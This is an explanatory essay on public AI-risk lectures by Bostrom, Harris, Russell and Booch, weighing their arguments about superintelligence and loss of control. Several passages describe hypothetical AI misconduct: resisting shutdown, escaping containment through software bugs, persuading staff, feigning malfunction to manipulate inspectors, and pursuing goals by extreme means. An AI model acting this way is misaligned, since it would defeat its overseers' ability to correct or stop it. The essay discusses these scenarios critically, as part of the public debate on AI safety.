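# Public lectures and TED talks on AI risk by prominent scientists

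## The talks and the doubts they faced

Between 2015 and 2023, a small number of academics and laboratory researchers gave public lectures about the danger that people could build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves and then lose control of it. The best-known lecturers spoke at TED, a conference that puts its talks online, or gave the Reith Lectures, an annual series on BBC radio. Most of them treated the danger as an engineering problem that researchers could solve if they started early enough. Many prominent AI researchers in 2015 thought the worry premature or silly, so the lectures are also a test of whether well-known scientists can change a field's opinion.

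### The basic ideas

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop an AI system that is pursuing aims they did not intend. The system does not have to be a robot, be conscious or have ill will.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want. Engineers build or train a system to achieve some objective, such as a high score, but that objective seldom captures everything they care about. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it settled on fielding thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them there only to absorb enemy fire. It easily beat the human players at a national tournament, and they insisted on a change of rules. The next year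 it won again, by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko achieved its objective by means that a decent admiral would reject. People who work on alignment worry that a system acting in the real world could likewise meet its stated objective in ways its designers would not want.

Superintelligence means a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, gave the classic account of how one might appear suddenly. A machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer machine, which could do the same again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In 2015 this was speculation, and no programmer had yet written code that could substantially improve itself. People could also lose control of machines that improved gradually, though they would have more warning.

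Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a capable system the same sub-goals. A system will probably not reach its goal if someone switches it off, and it has a better chance with more money, computing power or knowledge. A good enough planner would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive or rule. Bostrom applies this even to a harmless aim such as winning a game. If the claim is right, a slightly wrong objective is much more serious than an ordinary software bug, because the system has a reason to resist being fixed. Bostrom and others class this danger as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

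### Opinion in 2014 and 2015

Scientists had raised this worry long before it became famous. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, agreed that people would need to keep computers' goals consistent with their own, but was not convinced that this would be hard.

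Then progress stalled. By Khatchadourian's account, researchers divided the field into narrow problems such as vision and speech, and questions about what would follow from success came to seem distant, even silly. Outsiders took up those questions, above all the transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and death through technology. Bostrom was one of their leading thinkers. This association affected how scientists received the argument. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion". Bostrom said that academics had avoided the subject because it had long attracted cranks and they did not want to be mistaken for them. In a short essay, *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that people kept bringing up science fiction whenever machine intelligence was discussed.

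The field had considered the question once before the talks began, in 2009, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, convened a meeting at Asilomar in California. Most participants doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman of Cornell, a co-organiser, recalled that people were interested but sure it was "not going to happen". David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term consequences, was less comfortable and thought it was hubris to claim 99 per cent certainty of being safe for fifty years.

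Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. AI researchers quickly noticed that Musk, Gates and Hawking did not do AI research themselves.

The best-remembered reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could work on it productively now. He was still using the comparison a year later, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China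 Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

That joke contains several objections, some better than others. Ng had evidence that human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had by then been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people did, which suggested that human-level AI would need quite different methods. This was a fair reading of the systems of 2015. His claim that early work would be wasted is more speculative. One answer, found in Bostrom's essay, is that early funding would also draw able people into the field, so they would be in place once the problem became clearer. Ng's remaining point, that there was no path by which software would become conscious or "turn evil", does not address Bostrom's argument, in which the feared machine is indifferent to people and need not be conscious.

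Other senior figures also argued that AI was far off. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that it was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex" but conceded that the field would one day have to face the philosophical questions. He attributed much of the disagreement to time scales and said that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Ten years later, in 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that write essays and working code.

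Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters inside it. Russell answered the argument from distance with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspapers the next day, went for an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's "never" can fail overnight. It can't show that this one would, and AI has had plenty of promised breakthroughs that did not arrive. A case from AI itself is closer to the point. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that describing the content of an image would take at least another twenty years of research. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. (Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw.)

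Surprises of that kind were already changing opinions before Bostrom's TED talk went online, so the talks didn't start the shift. In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worked on safety. It led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk pledged ten million dollars for such research, and academics applied for it. Khatchadourian links the change of mood since Asilomar to deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on large amounts of data.

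A scientist could also doubt that human-level AI was near and still worry about it. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, told Bostrom that human-level AI would come "no sooner than 2070". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

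### The two platforms

TED began in 1984 as a conference on technology, entertainment and design. Anyone can nominate themselves or someone else to speak. According to TED, a selection team reads every nomination, and neither repeated nominations nor sponsorship will secure a place. Speakers receive travel, a conference pass and coaching, but no fee. Michigan Public's *Cloe Shasha Brooks* (2021) describes the work of one curator, who oversees the worldwide pool of nominations and a yearly search for new speakers. The organisers also select the audience, and not every talk goes online.

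TED's curators choose speakers by editorial judgment, which is quite different from peer review. TED requires peer-reviewed support for scientific and health claims at TEDx events, which are local and independently run, but no experiment available in 2015 could have settled a claim about superintelligence. An invitation to TED is good evidence that the curators found someone interesting and able to keep an audience's attention, but little evidence that the speaker's colleagues agree.

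The Reith Lectures are more academic. The BBC has chosen the lecturer since Bertrand Russell gave the first series in 1948. According to *The Reith Lectures*, a report from that year, the original plan was to invite an acknowledged authority to do original research and present it in four to seven broadcasts. Reisz noted in *Listen & learn* (2009) that most lecturers have been academics. Leon Bagrit spoke on automation in 1964, and the philosopher John Searle spoke on minds and brains in 1984. Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist chosen, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from his own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He gave four lectures, in Newcastle, Edinburgh, Manchester and London.

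TED limits talks to 18 minutes and enforces the limit. Chris Anderson, who runs the conference, explained why in an interview for a book on TED speaking, which Fortune's *Why TED talks are better than the last speech you sat through* (2014) reviews. He said that 18 minutes is long enough to be serious and short enough to hold attention, and that it makes people who usually speak for 45 minutes decide what they really want to say. The limit is a drawback, though, when the argument is a long chain of premises. At about 150 words a minute, a talk comes to some 2,700 words. An argument with six steps gets three minutes a step, which the speaker will normally spend making the step vivid, and replies to objections are the obvious thing to cut. The same book advises speakers to boil their ideas down to three main points, and Russell's 2017 TED talk offers "3 principles for creating safer AI".

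Talks also lose hedges, partly because time is short and partly because audiences want a vivid picture, which doesn't convey uncertainty. Bostrom's essay from early 2015 takes about two minutes to read, yet still has room to say that there might be some easy solution and that nobody has much information about when superintelligence will come. In the extract from his TED talk that CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, published, AI passes from the level of a village idiot to beyond a great physicist in "a few moments".

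More detail is lost when others summarize the talks. In Bostrom's poll of AI researchers, the median answer gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), a short notice of his TED talk, turned this into a forecast that superintelligence would arrive by 2040 or 2050. It dropped both the even odds and the distinction between a machine that equals people and one that far exceeds them. The notice appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which shares Bostrom's concern, so hostility can't explain the slip.

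### The main talks

| Speaker | Field of training | Date | Venue | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, some physics | March 2015 | TED, Vancouver | Solve the control problem before superintelligence arrives |
| Sam Harris | Philosophy, neuroscience | June 2016 | TEDSummit, Banff | The danger is real and people fail to feel it |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science | April 2017 | TED, Vancouver | Build machines that are unsure what people want |
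| Max Tegmark | Physics | April 2018 | TED, Vancouver | Plan for safety in advance; do not rely on learning from mistakes |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science | December 2021 | BBC Reith Lectures | The standard way of building AI is wrong; machines should defer to human preferences |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught | April 2023 | TED, Vancouver | Nobody has a workable plan, and failure would kill everyone |
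| Geoffrey Hinton | Psychology, AI | May 2023 | University of Cambridge | Digital intelligence may soon overtake ours and take control |
| Ilya Sutskever | Computer science | October 2023 | TED AI, San Francisco | Rivals will cooperate on safety as AI grows more powerful |

"Prominent scientist" fits some of these people better than others. Harris had a doctorate in neuroscience when he gave *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, but he was far better known as an author and podcaster, and Yudkowsky has no degree.

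### Three separate questions

The arguments in these talks are sound if their premises are true and their conclusions follow, regardless of applause or viewing figures. Whether the talks changed anyone's mind is a separate question, and the answer could differ between the general public and the machine learning researchers who build AI systems.

Even when a talk did persuade, it may have done so because of the speaker's standing. Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a speaker, apart from what the speaker says. In the Splinter interview, Hawking and Musk were dismissed on these grounds, as people not closely familiar with current technology. That is a reason to give their word less weight, but it does not affect Bostrom's reasoning. Similarly, a warning from Hinton may deserve more weight than one from Harris even if the two give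 identical reasons.

The order of the talks makes it hard to isolate the effect of a speaker's standing. A philosopher and a popular author spoke first, and Hinton spoke only in May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. A researcher who was unmoved by Bostrom in 2015 but listened to Hinton in 2023 may have been responding to Hinton's reputation or to eight years of progress in AI.

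## The arguments in Nick Bostrom's and Sam Harris's TED talks

Bostrom, in his March 2015 talk, and Harris, in his June 2016 talk, reached much the same conclusion, that people may build machines they cannot control. Bostrom reached it through a chain of arguments about what intelligence is and does. Harris spent most of his time arguing that superintelligence is coming and that people are not nearly frightened enough. Neither talk depends on technical results in AI, so a listener with no training can check most of the reasoning.

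### Small changes to a brain

Bostrom opened by saying that if Earth had formed one year ago, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds old. (Half an hour would be more accurate for the species, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) World output stayed almost flat for most of the last 10,000 years and then rose sharply. Bostrom asked what had caused such an odd situation.

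Bostrom pointed to the human brain, comparing Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 word symbols, with Edward Witten, a physicist known for his work on string theory. Their last common ancestor lived only about 250,000 generations ago, and complicated structures take a long time to evolve. Bostrom reasoned that the differences between the two brains must therefore be fairly minor, yet they took our ancestors from using broken branches to building ballistic missiles. He concluded that further changes to the brain, or to whatever does the thinking, could also have enormous consequences, and that superintelligence would be a very big change.

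The argument depends most on the premise that brains made the difference, and Bostrom's clock raises a doubt about it. Human brains stayed much the same for most of the ten minutes that humans have existed on that clock, while output took off only in the last two seconds. In the meantime, the stock of knowledge that people handed on to each other grew. Had Edward Witten been born 50,000 years ago, he would not have got far with string theory. Bostrom could reply that the brain made this accumulation possible, and that a machine can start with the accumulated knowledge in digital form. That seems right to a point, but it leaves open how quickly a better brain would change the world.

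### The line from mouse to Witten

The talk's best-known picture is a line. Most people, Bostrom said, imagine the village idiot at one end of intelligence and Witten or Einstein at the far end. He put the idiot and the genius almost side by side, well past the mouse and the chimpanzee, with a lot of empty space beyond them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn the same line years earlier, in an essay called *My Childhood Role Model*. As an argument it runs:

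1. A single scale can rank all minds, whether animal, human or artificial.
2. Human minds take up only a narrow stretch of that scale.
3. The scale continues far beyond the best human mind.
4. AI will not slow down as it passes through the human stretch.

Therefore AI will go from below any ordinary adult to above every genius in a very short time.

Bostrom used physics to support his claim that there is room for intelligence beyond the human level. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerves at 100 metres a second at most, but in a computer they can approach the speed of light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. These differences are good evidence that the brain is not the best possible thinking machine. They have no bearing on whether the range of human intelligence is narrow,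 which Bostrom has to assume to argue that AI would cross it in "a few moments".

Evidence on that premise already existed. Two months before the talk, Grace (2015) pointed out in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that chess programs had spent about four decades beating steadily better players. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800 on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results. A beginner scores around 800 and a world champion around 2800. It also reports that Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range.

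The history of Go can also support Bostrom, depending on the starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) presents both readings. Go programs took twenty years to progress from losing to children who played with a heavy handicap to beating the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Yet six months before that victory, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. Board games are also a narrow sample, and AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence might behave differently.

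Much of the line's appeal comes from how alike human brains are. If Einstein's brain is nearly the same as anyone else's, it seems that an engineer who can build an ordinary brain can soon build Einstein's. AI Impacts explains why this doesn't follow. Differences between people may come largely from slightly harmful mutations, which are weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that random additions would improve it. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

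Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, but noted that AI crossed it in less than 7 per cent of its 75-year history, or about five years. That is quick by historical standards but much slower than a few moments. The difference matters greatly to anyone who has to respond, because researchers can study nearly human systems before they have to deal with superhuman ones. The slower pace does not affect the claim that AI can go on improving past the human level.

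### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, rejected the single scale of intelligence in Bostrom's graph. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he gave the graph as the standard example of the mistake. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is unintelligent in most other respects. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Any overall score therefore depends on how much weight each goal and environment gets, and a different weighting would be just as reasonable.

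A single number can summarise much of an AI model's performance across different benchmarks, or standard tests. If skills were independent, a model's score on one benchmark would be a poor guide to its score on another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that one dimension accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists usually report for batteries of human tests.

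These percentages probably overstate the case against Kelly. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so a general upward trend can look like a general ability. Release date alone explained about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models, and also concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A single factor also leaves some patterns in the scores unexplained. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension, "Claudiness", which is a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) describe this profile as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

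These comparisons are all between models, but Bostrom's line also includes people. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to score people and models together. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single index can reproduce both rankings. Using four scales, the lab estimated that by late August 2026 the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, and on long practical tasks they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. The estimates come from a table of scores that was only 6 per cent full, so the exact placings are shaky, though the mismatch between human and machine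 profiles is much less so.

Bostrom's spacing of minds by intelligence is harder to defend than his ordering of them. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure gives the distance between two levels of AI capability a fixed meaning. A small gain in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, we can say whether the village idiot is close to Einstein only relative to a particular measure, such as years of engineering effort.

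The danger doesn't depend on ranking intelligence along a line, however. Bostrom said in the same talk that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends on people. A machine that was hopeless at some human skills could still get the upper hand if it was much better at planning, persuasion and programming. An uneven profile might even increase the danger. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that people who define intelligence too narrowly could miss the signs of a very capable system whose abilities do not look human.

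### A search that finds extreme solutions

Bostrom then turned from how able a machine might be to what it would do. He asked the audience to think of intelligence as an optimisation process, one that steers the future towards some particular set of outcomes. Suppose the goal is to make people smile. A weak system does useful or amusing things. A superintelligent one finds that it can do better by taking over the world and sticking electrodes into everyone's facial muscles. If the goal is to solve a hard mathematical problem, the best plan may be to turn the planet into a computer, and people become a threat because they might interfere. Bostrom called these cartoon examples and drew a general point from them:

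1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, and does not settle what the goal is.
2. A stronger search finds more effective means, including some that no designer imagined.
3. A stated goal usually leaves out much of what people care about.
4. The system acts in the real world and has no limit on how far it will go for its goal.

Therefore a powerful enough system will probably achieve its stated goal in a way that is terrible for people.

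Bostrom argued for the first three premises but assumed the fourth, although his argument depends on it at least as much as on the others. The writer Nicholas Carr denied something close to the fourth premise in a 2015 essay on his blog, Rough Type. Carr held that the power of computers comes largely from their mindlessness and that thinking machines would keep doing what their programmers told them to. A program that answers a question and then stops has no long-term plan for anyone to obstruct. On this view, a system doesn't acquire goals by becoming more capable, and a superintelligent system that worked like a reference book would be harmless.

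That objection works against the view that goals appear by themselves once a machine is clever enough. It is less reassuring about what people will choose to build. Customers want systems that get things done, and one of the Policy Lab's four scales exists because developers now compete on long tasks that a model has to complete by itself. Engineers are therefore adding goals on purpose. Whether they also add sensible limits depends on engineering practice, which can't be inferred from Bostrom's definition of intelligence.

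The first premise is also weaker than it sounds. Bostrom said that there is "no necessary connection" between being highly intelligent and having a worthwhile objective. There could still be a strong connection in practice, if the usual way of making machines intelligent also tends to give them decent aims. The smile example, in which a machine takes a one-line goal literally, now looks dated too, because current language models generally understand what such a request means. Understanding what people want is still different from being disposed to do it. Bostrom came close to this point later in the talk, when he said that a machine's values have to match ours in every new situation as well as in the familiar ones where we can easily check its behaviour.

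### Solving the problem in advance

Bostrom doubted that people could simply switch off such a machine or lock it up. He said a superintelligence could foresee an attempt to switch it off and plan around it, a problem that Russell later treated mathematically. A machine inside a sealed software environment might find a bug, as human hackers do all the time. If engineers disconnected the network cable, it might talk an employee into helping. It might also pretend to malfunction and manipulate the programmers who came to inspect it, or offer them the design of a useful device with a hidden side effect. These examples support Bostrom's claim that nobody should be confident of containing a superintelligence, but not his next remark that it will get out sooner or later.

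Bostrom argued that making a superintelligent machine is very hard, and that making a safe one requires solving a further problem. Somebody might solve the first problem without the second, so his main recommendation was that researchers work out the control problem in advance, so that a solution is ready when it is needed.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that useful work is possible before anyone knows how the machine will be built. Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars was aimed at this assumption. Bostrom conceded that some elements might have to wait for the details of the design, and claimed only that the odds of a good outcome improve with every part solved early. That claim doesn't depend on when human-level AI will arrive. Bostrom cited a poll of AI experts on the timing but added that nobody really knows. The claim also doesn't depend on a high probability of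 disaster, since a modest chance of losing everything would justify a good deal of research.

Bostrom was also fairly optimistic. He said that writing out everything people care about in a programming language would be hopeless, but that engineers might build a machine that uses its intelligence to learn what we value and is motivated to act on it. He did not explain how to give the machine that motivation.

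### Harris's three premises

Harris opened his talk by describing a "failure of intuition" about danger. People who hear that intelligent machines may destroy the species tend to find the idea cool, and he admitted that he did too. If he persuaded them instead that their grandchildren would probably starve, he said, nobody would call the talk interesting. If people enjoy thinking about a danger, their lack of fear is poor evidence that they are safe, but it isn't evidence that they are in danger.

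He then offered two doors. Behind one, people stop improving their machines for good, and Harris thought that only something like a nuclear war or an asteroid could bring that about. Behind the other, they carry on. Anyone who doubted that superintelligence would follow had to reject one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines.
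3. Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Therefore people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves.

Harris had already used the first two in a 2015 essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, where he described the brain as 1,200 cc of salty porridge. If something made of such material can think, a computer presumably can too. Kelly objected that only something very like living tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed. He may be right, but a machine need not think like people to outperform them.

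Harris called the third assumption, that humans are not at the peak of intelligence, the crucial insight. Kelly asked what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence is not us. The best answer comes from Bostrom's talk, where he noted that neurons are slow and that the brain has to fit inside a skull. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution, working under those constraints, had reached the highest level of intelligence that physics allows.

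The second assumption is more open to doubt than Harris allowed. He said that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will get us there in the end. Strictly, that is false, because a quantity can rise forever and still stay below a fixed level, as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. The human brain shows that no law of nature limits intelligence to below human level, but a particular method of building AI could still stop improving before it reaches that level. The two doors also leave out a third possibility, that governments deliberately stop the work. Harris thought intelligence was too valuable for that. He may be right, but this is a political forecast and needs political evidence.

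He added that machines smarter than people would begin to improve themselves. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang is sceptical. In a passage quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, he notes that plenty of people have an IQ of 130, but none of them can raise another person's from 70 to 100. However, engineers routinely edit, copy and retest software, whereas nobody can edit another person's brain. Chiang's comparison does show that intelligence alone is not enough to make something else more intelligent.

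Even if all three assumptions are true, they lead only to superintelligence, not to disaster. Harris's case for disaster depends on a further claim, made in passing, that the slightest divergence between the machines' goals and ours could destroy us. He supported it with a comparison to ants. People do not hate ants and sometimes step over them, but they wipe out a colony without a qualm when they want to put up a building. The comparison shows that indifference can be as deadly as malice, but not that the machines will be indifferent. AI developers design, train and test their systems before releasing them, whereas ants had no such role in making human beings. Harris also gave no argument that even the slightest divergence could be enough, and the nearest thing to one is Bostrom's account of extreme solutions.

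Harris was sharper on timing. He quoted Ng's Mars joke, without naming him, as an example of the alarming things AI researchers say to be reassuring. He argued that fifty years might not be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. He borrowed Russell's analogy that if aliens announced they would land in fifty years, nobody would wait until year forty-nine to prepare. This is a fair reply to complacency, but Harris went too far in calling the time horizon a complete non sequitur, since a distant date is a reason to do different work now, though not to do nothing.

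### Twenty thousand years in a week

Harris also argued that speed alone would put a machine beyond our control, even if it was no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so the machine should think a million times faster than the people who built it. In one week it would do a million weeks of thinking, or about 19,000 years, which Harris rounded to 20,000. By the same reasoning, a six-month lead over a rival is worth 500,000 years.

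The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the doubtful premise that a mind speeds up by the same factor as its parts. For the parts, a million is if anything too low, since a transistor switching a billion times a second is five million times as fast as a neuron firing 200 times a second. But the brain makes up for slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once. A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* cites an estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. A processor doing a billion operations a second, one after another, would need between one and twelve days to do as many as the brain does in a second.

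So the speed-up has to come from a great deal of hardware. Assuming, as a guess, that each synaptic operation takes one computer operation, running one brain a million times faster takes 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A leading AI chip in the mid-2020s could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this would take 100,000 to a million chips, and the whole team Harris described would need more. The chips would also have to exchange data fast enough to act as one fast mind, which is harder than running many slower copies side by side. A million copies would also do about 20,000 years of work in a week, but they could not build on each other's results in the same way.

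Kelly raised a different problem, which he called "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. That takes experiments, which can't go faster than the cell's metabolism. Similarly, he said that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

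If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and a machine does that part *s* times faster, a standard formula from computing gives the speedup of the whole project as 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). When *s* is a million, the project goes only about twice as fast if thinking is half the work, and about ten times as fast if it is nine-tenths. To get even half of Harris's million-fold gain, a researcher could spend no more than about thirty seconds a year waiting for anything in the outside world.

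Some kinds of work come much closer to that than others. In mathematics and much of programming, a machine can check its results without a laboratory, so Kelly's objection has little force there. A better thinker would also choose better experiments. Harris's own conclusion was about supervision. He asked how people could understand or constrain a mind that moved so fast, and even a hundredfold speedup would make that a serious worry, because people would still read at the same speed. His remark about a six-month lead is harder to defend, because he had war in mind, and a country that wants to turn ideas into weapons has to build factories at the ordinary pace.

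### Booch's reply

The engineer Grady Booch responded to Bostrom by name in his own TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, which was online by February 2017. He called fears of superintelligent AI unfounded. Booch was a chief scientist at IBM Research and a co-author of the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for designing software.

Booch's main argument was that engineers teach modern AI systems instead of programming them. To build a legal assistant, he would train it on a body of law, which he said would also give it the sense of mercy and justice that is part of the law. He would therefore trust such a machine as much as a well-trained human, or more. Booch was describing a strong practical connection between intelligence and decent aims, which Bostrom's wording allows for. He was right about the method, since developers now train their systems on vast amounts of human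 writing.

Training a system to understand mercy does not guarantee that it will be merciful. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses evolution to argue this in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Evolution in effect trained humans to reproduce, with pleasure as the reward, but people invented birth control so they could have the pleasure without reproducing. They understand what evolution selected them for and still do something else. The parallel is loose, since evolution has no foresight and cannot inspect its products, but it shows that training towards a goal can produce a creature with different goals. Booch gave no reason to think that engineers will avoid this problem.

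Booch also distinguished "super knowing" from "super doing". He argued that HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, threatened its crew only because it controlled the whole ship, and that a superintelligence would need similar control over the world. Limiting a system's access is a sensible precaution, but people give machines control because it is useful, and Booch was planning to do so himself. He had become involved in designing a crewed mission to Mars, and because a radio signal takes 13 minutes to arrive, he wanted to put mission control aboard the spacecraft in a system much like HAL. He also said that engineers can build systems that set goals and carry out plans.

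Much of the rest of Booch's talk does not answer Bostrom. Booch described Bostrom's argument as one about machines with an insatiable thirst for information, but information plays no special part in Bostrom's TED talk. He said, as reassurance, that a superintelligence would have to compete with human economies for resources, which is close to what Bostrom feared. He ended by joking that we can always unplug the machines, and did not address Bostrom's point that a capable machine would foresee this.

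Booch's last objection was that worry about superintelligence is a dangerous distraction from problems such as falling demand for human labour. Harris had included the same problem in his own case, saying that even a perfectly safe superintelligence could leave a few trillionaires on magazine covers while others starved. Concern about one takes attention and money from the other only if both draw on the same limited supply, and Booch offered no evidence that they do.

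### Speakers and their credentials

Bostrom said in his first sentence that he worked with mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists. He relied only lightly on their authority after that, citing the expert poll and some figures from physics. Harris hardly used science. Although he trained in neuroscience, his only point about the brain was that it consists of atoms. He took one idea each from I. J. Good and Russell, and treated the reassurances of AI researchers in general as a reason for fear. Booch relied most on professional experience. He spoke as a systems engineer with a NASA problem to solve, and he gave little other support for some of his firmest statements, such as "it ain't gonna happen".

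Bostrom's and Harris's backgrounds helped them make part of the case for AI risk. As a philosopher, Bostrom could separate the claim that AI will surpass us from the claim that it will do so quickly, and could notice that an intelligent system might not have good aims. Harris had studied the brain, so he could say with some authority that thought needs nothing beyond physics. A machine learning engineer in 2016 would have wanted an existing system that failed in the way Bostrom described, a measurement of how often it failed, and a change to its training that made the failure rarer. Neither talk included any of these. Harris said he had no solution beyond recommending that more people think about the problem, and he called for something like a Manhattan Project on safety. Bostrom did outline a design, a machine that learns what people value, but he gave no learning rule and no way to test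 whether the machine had learned the right thing.

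## Stuart Russell's lectures and the mathematics behind them

Russell agreed with Bostrom and Harris about the danger but traced it more specifically to how AI researchers define their task. Many of those researchers had learned the definition from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. By 2017 more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries used the book. Russell also proposed a replacement definition, and with colleagues at Berkeley he published a mathematical model of one small part of it. The model gave sceptical researchers exact assumptions to attack, which Bostrom's and Harris's talks had not.

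### What Russell thinks is wrong with AI

Russell calls the usual approach, in which engineers specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it, the "standard model". In slides for a 2020 lecture, he noted that control theory, statistics, operations research and economics work the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he credits the standard model with a great deal of progress in planning, perception and learning, but he objects that people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly in the real world. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules of chess define winning exactly.

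Russell had put the argument more precisely in a short piece for the website Edge in 2014, which machine learning researchers later rated in surveys. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad, even if the objective is only slightly wrong and the system does what its designers asked.

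The harm done by a wrong objective depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Suppose a factory has 100 hours to divide between speed and safety, and the value to the public is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. An even split is best and is worth 50. A machine whose objective includes only speed spends all 100 hours on it, and the value falls to zero. If its objective includes both but weights them 60 to 40 in favour of speed, it divides the hours 60 to 40, and the public loses only about 2 per cent. Russell's argument is therefore strongest when an objective leaves something out altogether. It gives much less support to Harris's claim that even the slightest divergence between a machine's goals and ours could destroy us.

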